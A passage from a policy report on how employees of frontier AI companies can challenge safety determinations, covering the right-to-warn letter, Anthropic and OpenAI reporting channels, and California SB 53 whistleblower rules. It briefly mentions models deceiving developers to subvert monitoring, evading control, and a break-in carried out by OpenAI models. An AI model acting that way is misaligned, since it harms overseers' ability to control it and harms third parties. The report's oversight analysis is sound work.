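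A further objection is that companies would become unmanageable. Achiam predicted that product teams would exclude safety staff from sensitive discussions if those staff reserved the right to attack a launch later. Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who had not signed the letter, disagreed, saying that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions knowing that her ethical concerns might delay or stop the launch. But she was describing concerns raised inside the company, and people may be less welcoming to a colleague who might publish. Daniel Ziegler, who signed the letter, told CNN that he wanted a culture and processes that let employees "speak out in targeted ways", which is a more modest aim than Achiam feared.

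Staff can also be wrong. The signatories did not define a "risk-related concern" or say how much evidence an employee should have. Their proposals would presumably have covered the evaluator, but they would also have covered someone who had misread the data. The proposals' best protection against error is the independent organisation, which could correct a mistake before it became public.

The employees turned out to be right in one early dispute. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint in the newspaper article accompanying the letter. Some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. According to Senator Warren's office, Microsoft later reversed its denial and acknowledged that it had tested the model in India before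 OpenAI's safety board gave approval. A record of the approval could settle this complaint because it concerned a skipped step, but no comparable record would show whether testers had found everything a model could do.

### Testimony and later letters

Jacob Hilton, another signatory, applied the letter's argument to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. He thought the framework was well drafted but warned that the teams implementing it might have "little recourse" if the company gave them too little time. William Saunders told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" and that there was a real risk it would miss important dangerous capabilities in future systems (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). He asked for a clear point of contact for insiders, legal protection, and third-party testing before and after deployment.

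His warning is closer to a complaint about weak elicitation than most public statements by former staff, but he did not identify a test that had produced a wrong determination. He was more specific about security, testifying that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models.

Later staff letters had less to do with test results. They concerned corporate structure and the use of models, and people could take a side without seeing confidential evaluations. Fortune (2025) reported that twelve former OpenAI employees asked in April 2025 to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, in which they accused it of abandoning its nonprofit roots. In February 2026, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees supported Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according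 to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the number of signatories later grew to nearly a thousand.

The largest letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was also the least like dissent. More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed it in July 2026, and Fortune (2026) put the number at more than 1,200. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and both companies officially endorsed the letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Staff ran little risk by signing alongside their own leaders, and their request covered the whole industry without challenging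 any company's threshold determination.

### What the principles would do for the evaluator

The ban on silencing agreements would help the evaluator most after leaving. A former employee could tell a reporter that the company treats uncertain results as reassuring without losing any vested equity. But confidentiality obligations would still cover the trial's results, and the ban does not protect a current employee's job or unvested shares. Jacob Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He did not lose the equity through a contract clause, but an employee in his position has a financial reason to stay on good terms with the company.

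Companies have adopted this principle most widely. OpenAI made its changes in May 2024. Anthropic also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreement and promised not to enforce existing ones against staff who raise safety concerns. AIWI cites a Future of Life Institute index that scores companies out of 10 on whether such agreements allow safety-related whistleblowing. Anthropic received 10, OpenAI and Google 7 each, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers 0. SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects.

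The anonymous process is more promising for a technical dispute. An independent organisation with expertise in biology could examine the interval and the pilot study without publishing either. Whoever raised the concern might be easy to identify, since only a handful of people would know the pilot result, but anonymity would still matter, as Leopold Aschenbrenner's experience suggests. By his own account, OpenAI officially warned the former researcher after he shared a memo on poor security with the board, and later told him that the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. The company's main stated reason for the firing was a leak of information.

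Companies have only partly adopted this principle. OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline in the spring of 2024, but Transformer reports that its whistleblower channels run through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. Neither the hotline nor SB 53 gives the evaluator an outside expert who must look at the trial.

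A culture of open criticism would allow the evaluator to tell the public that staff disagree about the trial, and perhaps to give the result if the company did not regard it as intellectual property. It is harder to establish whether a company has adopted such a culture than whether it has deleted a clause. Staff of several companies added personal comments to *Pacing the Frontier*, but these were general warnings without confidential test results.

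Only the protection for last-resort disclosure would let the evaluator publish the full interval against the company's wishes. It requires the other processes to have failed first, but the signatories did not define failure. A company that ignores the objection has clearly failed to deal with it. But if the board consults independent experts and then sides with management, the process has arguably worked, and the evaluator would have no right to publish. If employees could instead decide that a process has failed whenever they still believe the result is wrong, they would have close to the unlimited discretion that Achiam feared.

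AIWI's account of the changes since 2024 lists no company that has promised to tolerate the publication of confidential information in this way. SB 53 protects certain reports to authorities and within the company, but not disclosures to the press.

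## Company reporting channels: breaking the framework versus disagreeing with its result

An employee can dispute a threshold determination internally in two ways. One is a *noncompliance report*, made through a company channel, that the company has broken its own safety framework. The other is technical feedback that the analysis behind the determination, or its conclusion, is mistaken. In the worked example, "we never ran the second trial we promised" belongs in a noncompliance report, while "the trial was too small to rule out a doubling" is technical feedback.

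A company normally has to investigate a report that someone broke the framework, and the investigator can compare what people did with a written rule. The company only has to consider feedback that disagrees with a determination. But that feedback can reach the decision-makers before the determination is final, whereas an investigation may find that everyone followed the rules and leave a doubtful determination in place.

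### Anthropic's noncompliance policy

In November 2025, Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy but planned to share more soon, according to *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of an index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Anthropic published a policy on noncompliance reports the following month. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) pointed out that it covered only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Separate, nonpublic policies covered other misconduct and violations of law.

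Anthropic released a revised policy to staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March. It added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. To trigger an investigation, an employee has to make a formal report, by email or through an anonymous hotline. The policy protects reports made in good faith, so an employee who honestly misreads a rule should be safe from retaliation.

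The informal route suits a disagreement about wording, because the evaluator could ask how the company interprets its threshold without accusing anyone of breaking a rule. But this route doesn't require anyone to gather evidence or reach a finding.

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy commits Anthropic to investigate formal reports promptly, document each report and its findings, and take proportional corrective action if a report is substantiated. The Board receives quarterly updates on reports of potential noncompliance, including unsubstantiated ones. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the Board promptly and may also inform the public. A rejected report therefore reaches the Board up to three months later, perhaps only as a line in a summary, and a model could be in public use for most of that time.

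Anthropic also advises staff to leave technical details out of their reports. This is understandable, since test results can be sensitive and, according to AIWI, the anonymous channel in the 2025 version ran on software from an outside firm, NAVEX. The advice does little harm when the complaint is about a skipped trial, because the promise to run the trial and the lack of any record of it are enough to start an investigation. It is a bigger problem when the complaint is about weak elicitation, because an investigator told only that "the tests were inadequate" cannot assess whether refusals lowered the model group's scores. The investigator could ask for the details later, but supplying them might identify an anonymous reporter.

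### Feedback on the risk report

Internal comments go with a Risk Report to the people who approve it and those who oversee them. The drafters may also use the comments to improve the report, so they could add the evaluator's confidence interval before anyone approves it, without the evaluator having to allege a breach.

Employees need access to the evidence to give useful feedback. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed guaranteed access to the unredacted Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It explained that some information might be both material to the risk assessment and too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grew. A dissenter would particularly need that information. A member of the testing team might well be among the 200, but the policy does not specify how the company chooses them.

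The guarantee of access also applies to the final report, whereas the company collects feedback on the draft, so someone who first sees the unredacted evidence in the final version may be too late to influence the determination. They can still object to the public version, and Anthropic expects employees with the unredacted text to raise concerns if the redactions prevent outsiders from judging the report's conclusions. They would have to persuade one of the parties that can declare a report "significantly redacted": the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the Board or the Trust.

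There is some evidence that internal criticism can change a risk report. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes several rounds of revision with METR and its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. Both saw evidence that was not in the report and wrote reviews. They endorsed Anthropic's assessment of the risk level but doubted some of the argument and evidence. Anthropic substantially revised its threat models (its accounts of how a model could cause harm) after working with them. In February 2026, it also gave the stress-testing team, and technical employees more broadly, the redacted text of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

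The stress-testers had been asked to criticise, which put them in an easier position than a single evaluator who contradicts management. Because they accepted the conclusion, the episode does not show what happens when internal reviewers reject one.

### The evaluator's objections under Anthropic's rules

Suppose that the developer in the worked example used Anthropic's procedures. The five objections would then fare as follows.

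| Objection | As a noncompliance report | As feedback on the draft |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Weak elicitation | Arguable, because the policy requires "significant effort" to investigate risks but no particular method | The testers could rerun the trial without refusals |
| (b) Misread wording | Weak, because the Responsible Scaling Officer has authority to interpret the policy | The chief executive and the officer would see the rival reading |
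| (c) Skipped step | Strong, because the company promised a trial and has no record of one | The company could run the trial before approval |
| (d) Omitted evidence | Fairly strong if the full report omits the pilot study, weaker if only the public version does | The drafters could add the pilot and the interval |
| (e) Weak safeguards | Strong only if the filters fall short of a written commitment | The chief executive and the officer could reconsider the release plans |

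In its 2024 review, Anthropic treated weak elicitation as a failure to meet "the full letter" of its requirements. The rules have since become more general, which makes them harder to break. In October 2024 the company replaced some specific testing methods with a requirement to match the effort expected of potential adversaries. It had a sensible reason, since specific methods can become outdated as research advances. The evaluator would have had a good case under the October 2024 rule, because a determined attacker would try to get around the refusals. Under version 3.4, management could reply that a trial with 40 people was already a "significant effort".

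Anthropic has dealt with disputes over wording by amending the text, as it did twice in 2026 with the automated research threshold. The Board must approve such changes, in consultation with the Trust. For the evaluator, an amendment might settle how the company reads the threshold next time without reopening the earlier determination.

Even reporting the skipped trial would not guarantee a new determination. Proportional corrective action could mean running the trial, or it could mean recording the lapse and changing the procedure, as Anthropic did after it finished its evaluations three days late. The investigator would also have to judge whether the lapse involved a material safety risk, which determines whether the Board is told promptly. That judgment depends partly on how dangerous the model is, which is what the evaluator and management disagree about.

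The omitted evidence consists of a pilot study that found a ratio of 2.3 and a confidence interval. Anthropic's Risk Reports must document its capability evaluations and their results, so leaving out the pilot study would be hard to justify. The company may redact the study from the public version, but it must disclose the redaction. The confidence interval is calculated from results already in the report, so omitting it looks more like poor analysis than a breach.

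An objection to safeguards becomes a noncompliance report when the safeguards fall short of what the company promised. For biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as robust as its existing ones, and it must track and report noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in a Risk Report. If the filters became weaker and Anthropic did not record the change, that could breach the policy. The evaluator's complaint, however, is a judgment about risk, that the filters are too weak for this model even if they work as described.

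The dissenter may not learn much about the outcome. Version 3.4 requires the company to document its findings on a noncompliance report and update the Board, but not to explain the result to the person who filed the report or to reply to feedback. An evaluator who receives the final Risk Report can still check whether the drafters added the interval or the pilot study.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer's two roles

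By default, reports that Anthropic has broken its policy go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who approve its threshold determinations. An evaluator who believes the officer misread a threshold would therefore normally send the complaint to that same officer. In December 2025, AIWI identified Jared Kaplan as the officer.

This arrangement has practical advantages because the officer knows the policy well and has the authority to correct a mistake quickly, for instance by ordering a missing trial. But the officer also has a reason to defend the original decision, and an employee who expects an unfair hearing may not report at all.

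According to AIWI, the 2025 version of the noncompliance policy directed reports about the officer's behaviour to Anthropic's President instead. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy offers stronger safeguards. Staff can remain anonymous and choose among several recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the Board.

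It is unclear whether approving a doubtful determination counts as "conduct". If it does, almost any noncompliance report about a determination could go to a Board member, because the officer approves every determination. If "conduct" covers only personal wrongdoing, the evaluator's report could stay with executives. The chief executive approves the same determinations, but the policy has no equivalent rule for reports about the chief executive's conduct. It also doesn't require the Board member to be independent of management.

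Anthropic also commissions a third party, roughly once a year, to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. It says the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer might notice a missing trial but would have no mandate to decide whether 1.67 was too close to 2.0.

### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) invited staff to report misconduct, including violations of law or company policy, to managers, human resources, the legal team or an anonymous Integrity Line. On 12 January, OpenAI (2026) adopted a revised version that also has a separate category, "AI Safety Concerns", for any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm. Examples include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, gaps in red-teaming (testing by simulated attack), insufficient safeguards, and emerging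 risks from new capabilities.

All five of the evaluator's objections could fit this category, so OpenAI's channel covers more than Anthropic's noncompliance process. But OpenAI promises less for safety concerns than for reports of misconduct. When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, gathers documents, interviews those involved, and normally updates the reporter within 30 days. When someone raises a safety concern, its Compliance team consults subject-matter experts to check whether the right people made the decision and had enough information. OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation.

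Compliance may then pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or it may conclude that the appropriate people were already involved in the decision. A dispute about a determination can therefore reach the advisory group or the board, but the policy gives the employee no right to send it there. Compliance tells the employee when its review ends, and OpenAI warns that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction.

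The check would help the evaluator most if the decision-makers lacked some of the evidence. If the Safety Advisory Group did not know about the pilot study, or about the refusals that lowered the scores, Compliance would have good reason to send the matter back. If the group had seen the full interval and still judged the model below the threshold, the review would probably end there. OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a difficult decision to consider whether it was made with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is a reasonable rule for a company that must make uncertain decisions, but the evaluator may be disputing whether the reasoning was sound.

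The skipped trial is harder to classify. OpenAI treats *intentional* violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, which leads to an investigation, but it also lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, and safety concerns do not lead to one. In the framework's April 2025 version, OpenAI promised to "track and appropriately investigate" any reported noncompliance. The evaluator could rely on that promise, but would have a clearer claim to a formal investigation with evidence that someone skipped the trial on purpose.

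OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without its participation. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision, and OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update on its voluntary commitments that the Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The board therefore has the power to act on a dissent that reaches it.

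In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a preliminary assessment of the revision, AIWI judged that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. AIWI welcomed the separate safety category and the larger role for Compliance, which partly addressed its concern about the legal team's involvement. But it found no appeals process, no direct route to the board's safety committee for employees who disagree with an outcome, and no information about how OpenAI monitors the system.

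AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's, although the only other published policy was Anthropic's partial one. AIWI also has an interest in the result, because it campaigns for companies to publish these policies and had discussed its criticisms of the 2024 version with OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already working on a revision. Readers can check most of AIWI's findings against the policy's text, but it is harder to check how independent Compliance is in practice, and AIWI left that question open.

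### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by late January 2026, according to AIWI. Transformer asked Meta and Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, whether they were willing to publish theirs, but neither responded.

xAI does have a policy. It told the institute in a July 2025 survey, recorded in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), that it kept the policy private because it applied only to xAI employees. That is a weak reason, since OpenAI's policy also applies to its own personnel and is public. xAI's policy was still private in November, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) shows.

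Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight companies on what their policies protect. For protecting reports about breaches of safety frameworks and other safety commitments, three companies received 10 out of 10 and five received 0. For reports about suppressed evaluation results and inadequate disclosure of risk, two received 8 and the others 0. Some of the zeros may reflect missing information. A private policy may protect staff well, but outsiders cannot see whether it covers a technical disagreement, so they cannot credit the company for it.

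### How much staff use these channels

Companies have published very little about how often employees use these channels or what happens afterwards. AIWI wants them to regularly publish the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, and rates of retaliation. It notes that Anthropic informally shared some usage information during a review with METR and has committed to monitoring compliance with its noncompliance policy. That commitment does not extend to publishing the results. As of December 2025, OpenAI had not committed to publishing such statistics, according to Transformer.

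A simple count of reports would be hard to interpret, because few reports could mean either that a company follows its rules or that staff do not trust the channel. AIWI claims on its campaign page to have evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies. For threshold disputes, separate counts of reports about skipped steps and reports about contested judgments would be more useful, along with how often the company changed its determination in each group.

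According to Securities and Exchange Commission figures cited by AIWI, the whistleblower had first reported inside the company in 75% of successful cases in 2021 and in 95% of documented retaliation cases. If the two groups were comparable, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not: (0.95 / 0.75) / (0.05 / 0.25) = 6.3. The true ratio could be quite different, because successful cases and retaliation cases are different groups. Employers also have less opportunity to punish someone for reporting to a regulator if they never hear about the report.

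Anonymity reduces the risk of retaliation for a noncompliance report if its contents do not reveal the author. An evaluator who comments on a draft Risk Report will often be known to the drafters. Version 3.4 includes a promise of protection from retaliation in the clause on noncompliance reports, but not in the feedback procedure.

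## What SB 53 protects: who may report, what, to whom, and with what remedy

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has prohibited frontier developers from punishing certain employees for certain reports about AI risk, regardless of company policy. The law added three sections to the state's Labor Code. Section 1107 defines the terms, section 1107.1 sets out the protections and remedies, and section 1107.2 is one sentence on how to count damage. An older provision, section 1102.5, protects employees in every industry who report a breach of the law.

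Section 1107.1 (reproduced on FindLaw) covers two kinds of report. On the *danger route*, an employee reports that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. On the *violation route*, an employee reports that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules, which among other things require a large developer to follow its own safety framework. Both routes require the employee to have *reasonable cause to believe* the claim, so an employee who is reasonably mistaken is still protected.

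Section 1107 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

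Under section 1107.2, a fall in share value does not count towards the billion dollars in damage that a risk or incident must involve. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, described this as a limit on what a whistleblower could sue to recover, but the section does not concern the whistleblower's own losses.

### Which developers the law binds

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations applies to all the computing used to train a model. According to the enacted text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company that used 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would be covered, because the two stages total 1.1 × 10^26.

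Companies rarely publish these totals. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, lists only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one.

On 4 December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by the company's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), was a response to OpenAI's publication of similar training data. *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post (backslashN, 2026), quotes Anthropic's remark that many of the models used "considerably less" and adds that the figures cover post-training, including reinforcement learning.

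The law probably binds Anthropic all the same. A company meets the definition if it has trained even one model above the threshold, and "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the disclosure was consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceeding 10^26. Anthropic also prepares compliance documents for SB 53, which suggests that it considers itself bound. But an employee who had to prove in court that the law applies might need the company's own training records.

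The disclosure also affects which models Anthropic's staff can report on. The Labor Code defines catastrophic risk in terms of a developer's "foundation models", which have no minimum amount of computing, while the transparency rules define it in terms of "frontier models", which must exceed 10^26 operations. If Anthropic is a frontier developer, its covered employees can therefore report a danger from any Claude model. They would find it harder to use one of the smaller models as the basis for reporting that the company broke a transparency rule, because most of those rules do not apply to smaller models.

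IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises comments by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said the company had been recommending a lower training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations since June. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. He also said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation.

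OpenAI, whose models carried out the break-in, proposed a different remedy. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A lower compute threshold might not have required the company to report the break-in, since most of the incidents that developers must report involve death or injury. Employees are less restricted in what they can report, because SB 53 already protects reports of danger from developing a model as well as from releasing it.

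By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, still lists the choice of companies among the design questions California faces.

### Covered employees and everyone else

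SB 53's own protections belong to *covered employees*, meaning employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or property damage;
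- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury; or
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The list of incidents determines which jobs qualify for protection, not what employees may report. An employee can be responsible for managing the risk of an incident that never happens, and the danger route covers foreseeable risks. The text therefore does not support the San Francisco Public Press's conclusion that staff are mostly unprotected until harm has occurred. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) relies on the same reading when it objects that concerns should not need to result in such dramatic events.

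It is less clear how many employees the definition covers. On a broad reading, according to LawAI, anyone with some responsibility for information security could qualify, because stolen weights can lead to property damage. On a narrow reading, only the safety team qualifies, or only its members who deal specifically with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but that a court may have to decide.

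The evaluator in the worked example should qualify on either reading, since testing whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology is part of assessing a catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether the 16 technical staff whom Anthropic surveyed about Opus 4.6 would qualify. Their answers informed a threshold determination, but some of them may have had ordinary engineering jobs, and a court might not accept that answering a survey made them "responsible" for assessing risk.

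Section 1102.5 still protects employees outside the definition if they have reasonable cause to believe that the information they report discloses a violation of law, and section 1107.1 confirms that this includes violations of SB 53. An engineer outside the safety team would therefore be protected for reporting that the company had skipped a trial required by its safety framework, but neither section would protect the engineer for reporting only that the model was dangerous.

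| Person | Report of a danger without a violation | Report of a violation of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected by section 1107.1 | Protected by sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 |
| Other employee | Not protected | Protected by section 1102.5 |
| Contractor | Not protected, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee | Not protected, with the same exception |
| Outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected |

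SB 53's omission of contractors is important because frontier developers often use them for red-teaming and safety evaluations, as LawAI points out. A contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are really an employee. If the developer in the worked example had hired an outside laboratory to run its biology trial, the people who knew the pilot study best would have no protection under SB 53 for reporting it or for helping a government investigation.

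Luskin suggests another remedy for employees whom SB 53 does not cover. California courts allow employees to sue for wrongful discharge if their dismissal violates public policy, and such a claim does not depend on SB 53's definitions. But it helps only people who have lost their jobs, and they would need to identify a public policy that their dismissal violated.

### Permitted recipients

A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. The employee does not have to report internally first. The list does not include the press or the general public, and LawAI notes that there is no explicit exception even for imminent danger.

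Some of these terms are vague. Luskin asks whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the United States'. California's is the natural reading, since elsewhere in SB 53 the Attorney General sues developers for the state and reports to its Legislature. Both Luskin and LawAI doubt whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority".

Section 1102.5 protects reports to any colleague with authority to investigate, but section 1107.1 requires that the colleague also be a *covered* employee, meaning one responsible for critical safety risks. A human resources or compliance officer may have the authority without that responsibility. An employee reporting a danger but no violation of law would therefore be safer going to a superior.

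The California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports, is also missing from the list, but an employee can still report a violation to it under section 1102.5 because it is a government agency. Covered employees may also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, which refers calls to the appropriate authority.

These rules can protect some ordinary technical feedback, because Section 1107.1 does not require a special form or an accusation of wrongdoing. Comments on a draft Anthropic Risk Report go to the chief executive, who has authority over the staff, so a comment could be a protected disclosure if its content met the test for a danger or a violation. This would partly make up for the fact that Anthropic's feedback procedure does not promise protection from retaliation. A comment saying only that a confidence interval is wide would probably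 not qualify.

Developers cannot use a confidentiality agreement to block a protected report, so the evaluator could send the Attorney General the pilot study and the full interval. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. The Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets and security. But LawAI found no general requirement that recipients of external reports keep the reporter's identity confidential. The Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal government body, which could matter for classified work.

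### The anonymous internal process

A large frontier developer must provide a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report dangers and violations anonymously. It must send the reporter a monthly update on the investigation and on any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except for any officer or director whom an employee has accused of wrongdoing.

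The monthly updates give people who report a concern more information than Anthropic's noncompliance procedure, under which Anthropic does not promise to tell them the outcome. But SB 53 does not entitle the evaluator to a reasoned answer on the science. "We have reviewed the trial and plan no further action" might satisfy the duty to give an update.

All frontier developers, large or not, must tell covered employees about their rights. They can either display a notice at work and give new and remote staff an equivalent one, or send a written notice every year that each covered employee acknowledges. If companies have to decide who receives the written notice, their lists would show how they interpret "covered employee".

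The statute requires less for using the internal process than for protection from retaliation. An employee needs only a *good faith* (honest) belief to use the process. Protection also requires *reasonable cause*, meaning that what the employee knew gave the belief an adequate basis. Suppose an employee hears a rumour that the company never ran a promised trial and reports it without checking the trial records, which are open to all staff. A court could find the belief unreasonable even if it was honest.

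LawAI points out that if the company discovers who sent an anonymous report and punishes that person, the employee will have used the process correctly and still have no claim under section 1107.1. Nothing explicitly bars companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters, and there are few possible senders if only covered employees can use the channel. An employee who wants to rely on the law should therefore keep a record of the evidence behind their belief, even when reporting anonymously.

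LawAI also criticises the statute for not defining a "reasonable" reporting process, which could allow the company's own lawyers, or an executive who might be the subject of a report, to run it.

### Proving retaliation

An employer can usually offer another reason for a dismissal, so SB 53 divides the burden of proof. Suppose the evaluator tells the Attorney General about the missing second trial, and a month later the company dismisses the evaluator, citing missed deadlines.

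The evaluator must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal, a standard called *preponderance of the evidence*. The report need not have been the main reason. An email in which a manager complained about it might be enough.

The company must then show by *clear and convincing evidence*, a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed the evaluator anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Records of missed deadlines from before the report would help. If the court thought it only 60% likely that the company would have dismissed the evaluator over the deadlines alone, the company would lose.

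A recent dismissal at OpenAI shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish an employer's motive. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, the company dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. She had opposed a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI says it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. TechSpot, citing press reports, adds that the decision did not result from any issues she might have raised.

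If her objections had been protected reports under SB 53, she would have had to show that they contributed to her dismissal. The order of events would be some evidence, but probably not enough alone. OpenAI would then have needed clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her over the discrimination complaint anyway. A court could examine how the company investigated the complaint and how it had treated similar ones, which outsiders cannot do from the published accounts.

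The objections may fall outside the statute, so the case might never get that far. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI fires executive who opposed ‘Adult Mode’ for alleged discrimination* (2026), Beiermeister was concerned about user well-being and child safety. Sexual content could harm many users without causing the kind of single incident that SB 53 requires for a catastrophic risk, and the law's transparency rules do not forbid such content. It is also uncertain whether a head of product policy is a covered employee. Section 1102.5 could apply to such an objection if the person raising it had reasonable cause to believe that the plan broke another law, such as one protecting children.

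### Injunctions, money and penalties

An employee can ask a California superior court for an injunction before the main case is decided. The employee must show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the court must consider whether retaliation would discourage other covered employees from asserting their rights. The injunction stays in force while the company appeals. An injunction ordering the company to keep the person employed could be especially valuable to someone whose equity is about to vest. The company may still discipline or dismiss the employee for unrelated conduct.

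A court may also award a successful plaintiff reasonable attorney's fees. The availability of damages is less certain. Luskin objects that the statute, unlike typical whistleblower laws, does not specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and predicts litigation over what is available. LawAI assumes that a whistleblower who sues would be entitled to damages. SB 53 preserves remedies under other state laws, which supports LawAI's view, but an employee cannot tell from section 1107.1 alone how much a successful claim would bring.

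According to LawAI, California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for violating the state's whistleblower protections. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in that much in about ten and a half minutes. The maximum penalty for breaking SB 53's transparency rules is $1 million per violation. Private lawsuits are likely to deter large developers more than the whistleblower fine does, because they bring legal costs and publicity. They are a weaker deterrent if employees have agreed to private arbitration, which Luskin notes SB 53 still permits.

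### How the drafts narrowed

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, after Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed his earlier and broader AI bill, SB 1047. The February version, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), extended whistleblower protections to all of a developer's employees. It also protected corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisors involved in "assessing, managing, or addressing" risk. The final law uses that phrase to limit which employees it protects, and it no longer covers contractors or advisors.

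The February version was narrower in other respects. It required a risk to more than 100 people, not 50, or more than $1 billion in damage. The only violations it covered were false or misleading statements about how a developer managed critical risk. In July, Senator Scott Wiener added transparency duties for the largest developers, announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, so employees could report breaches of more rules. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September then reduced the number of people who could report a danger.

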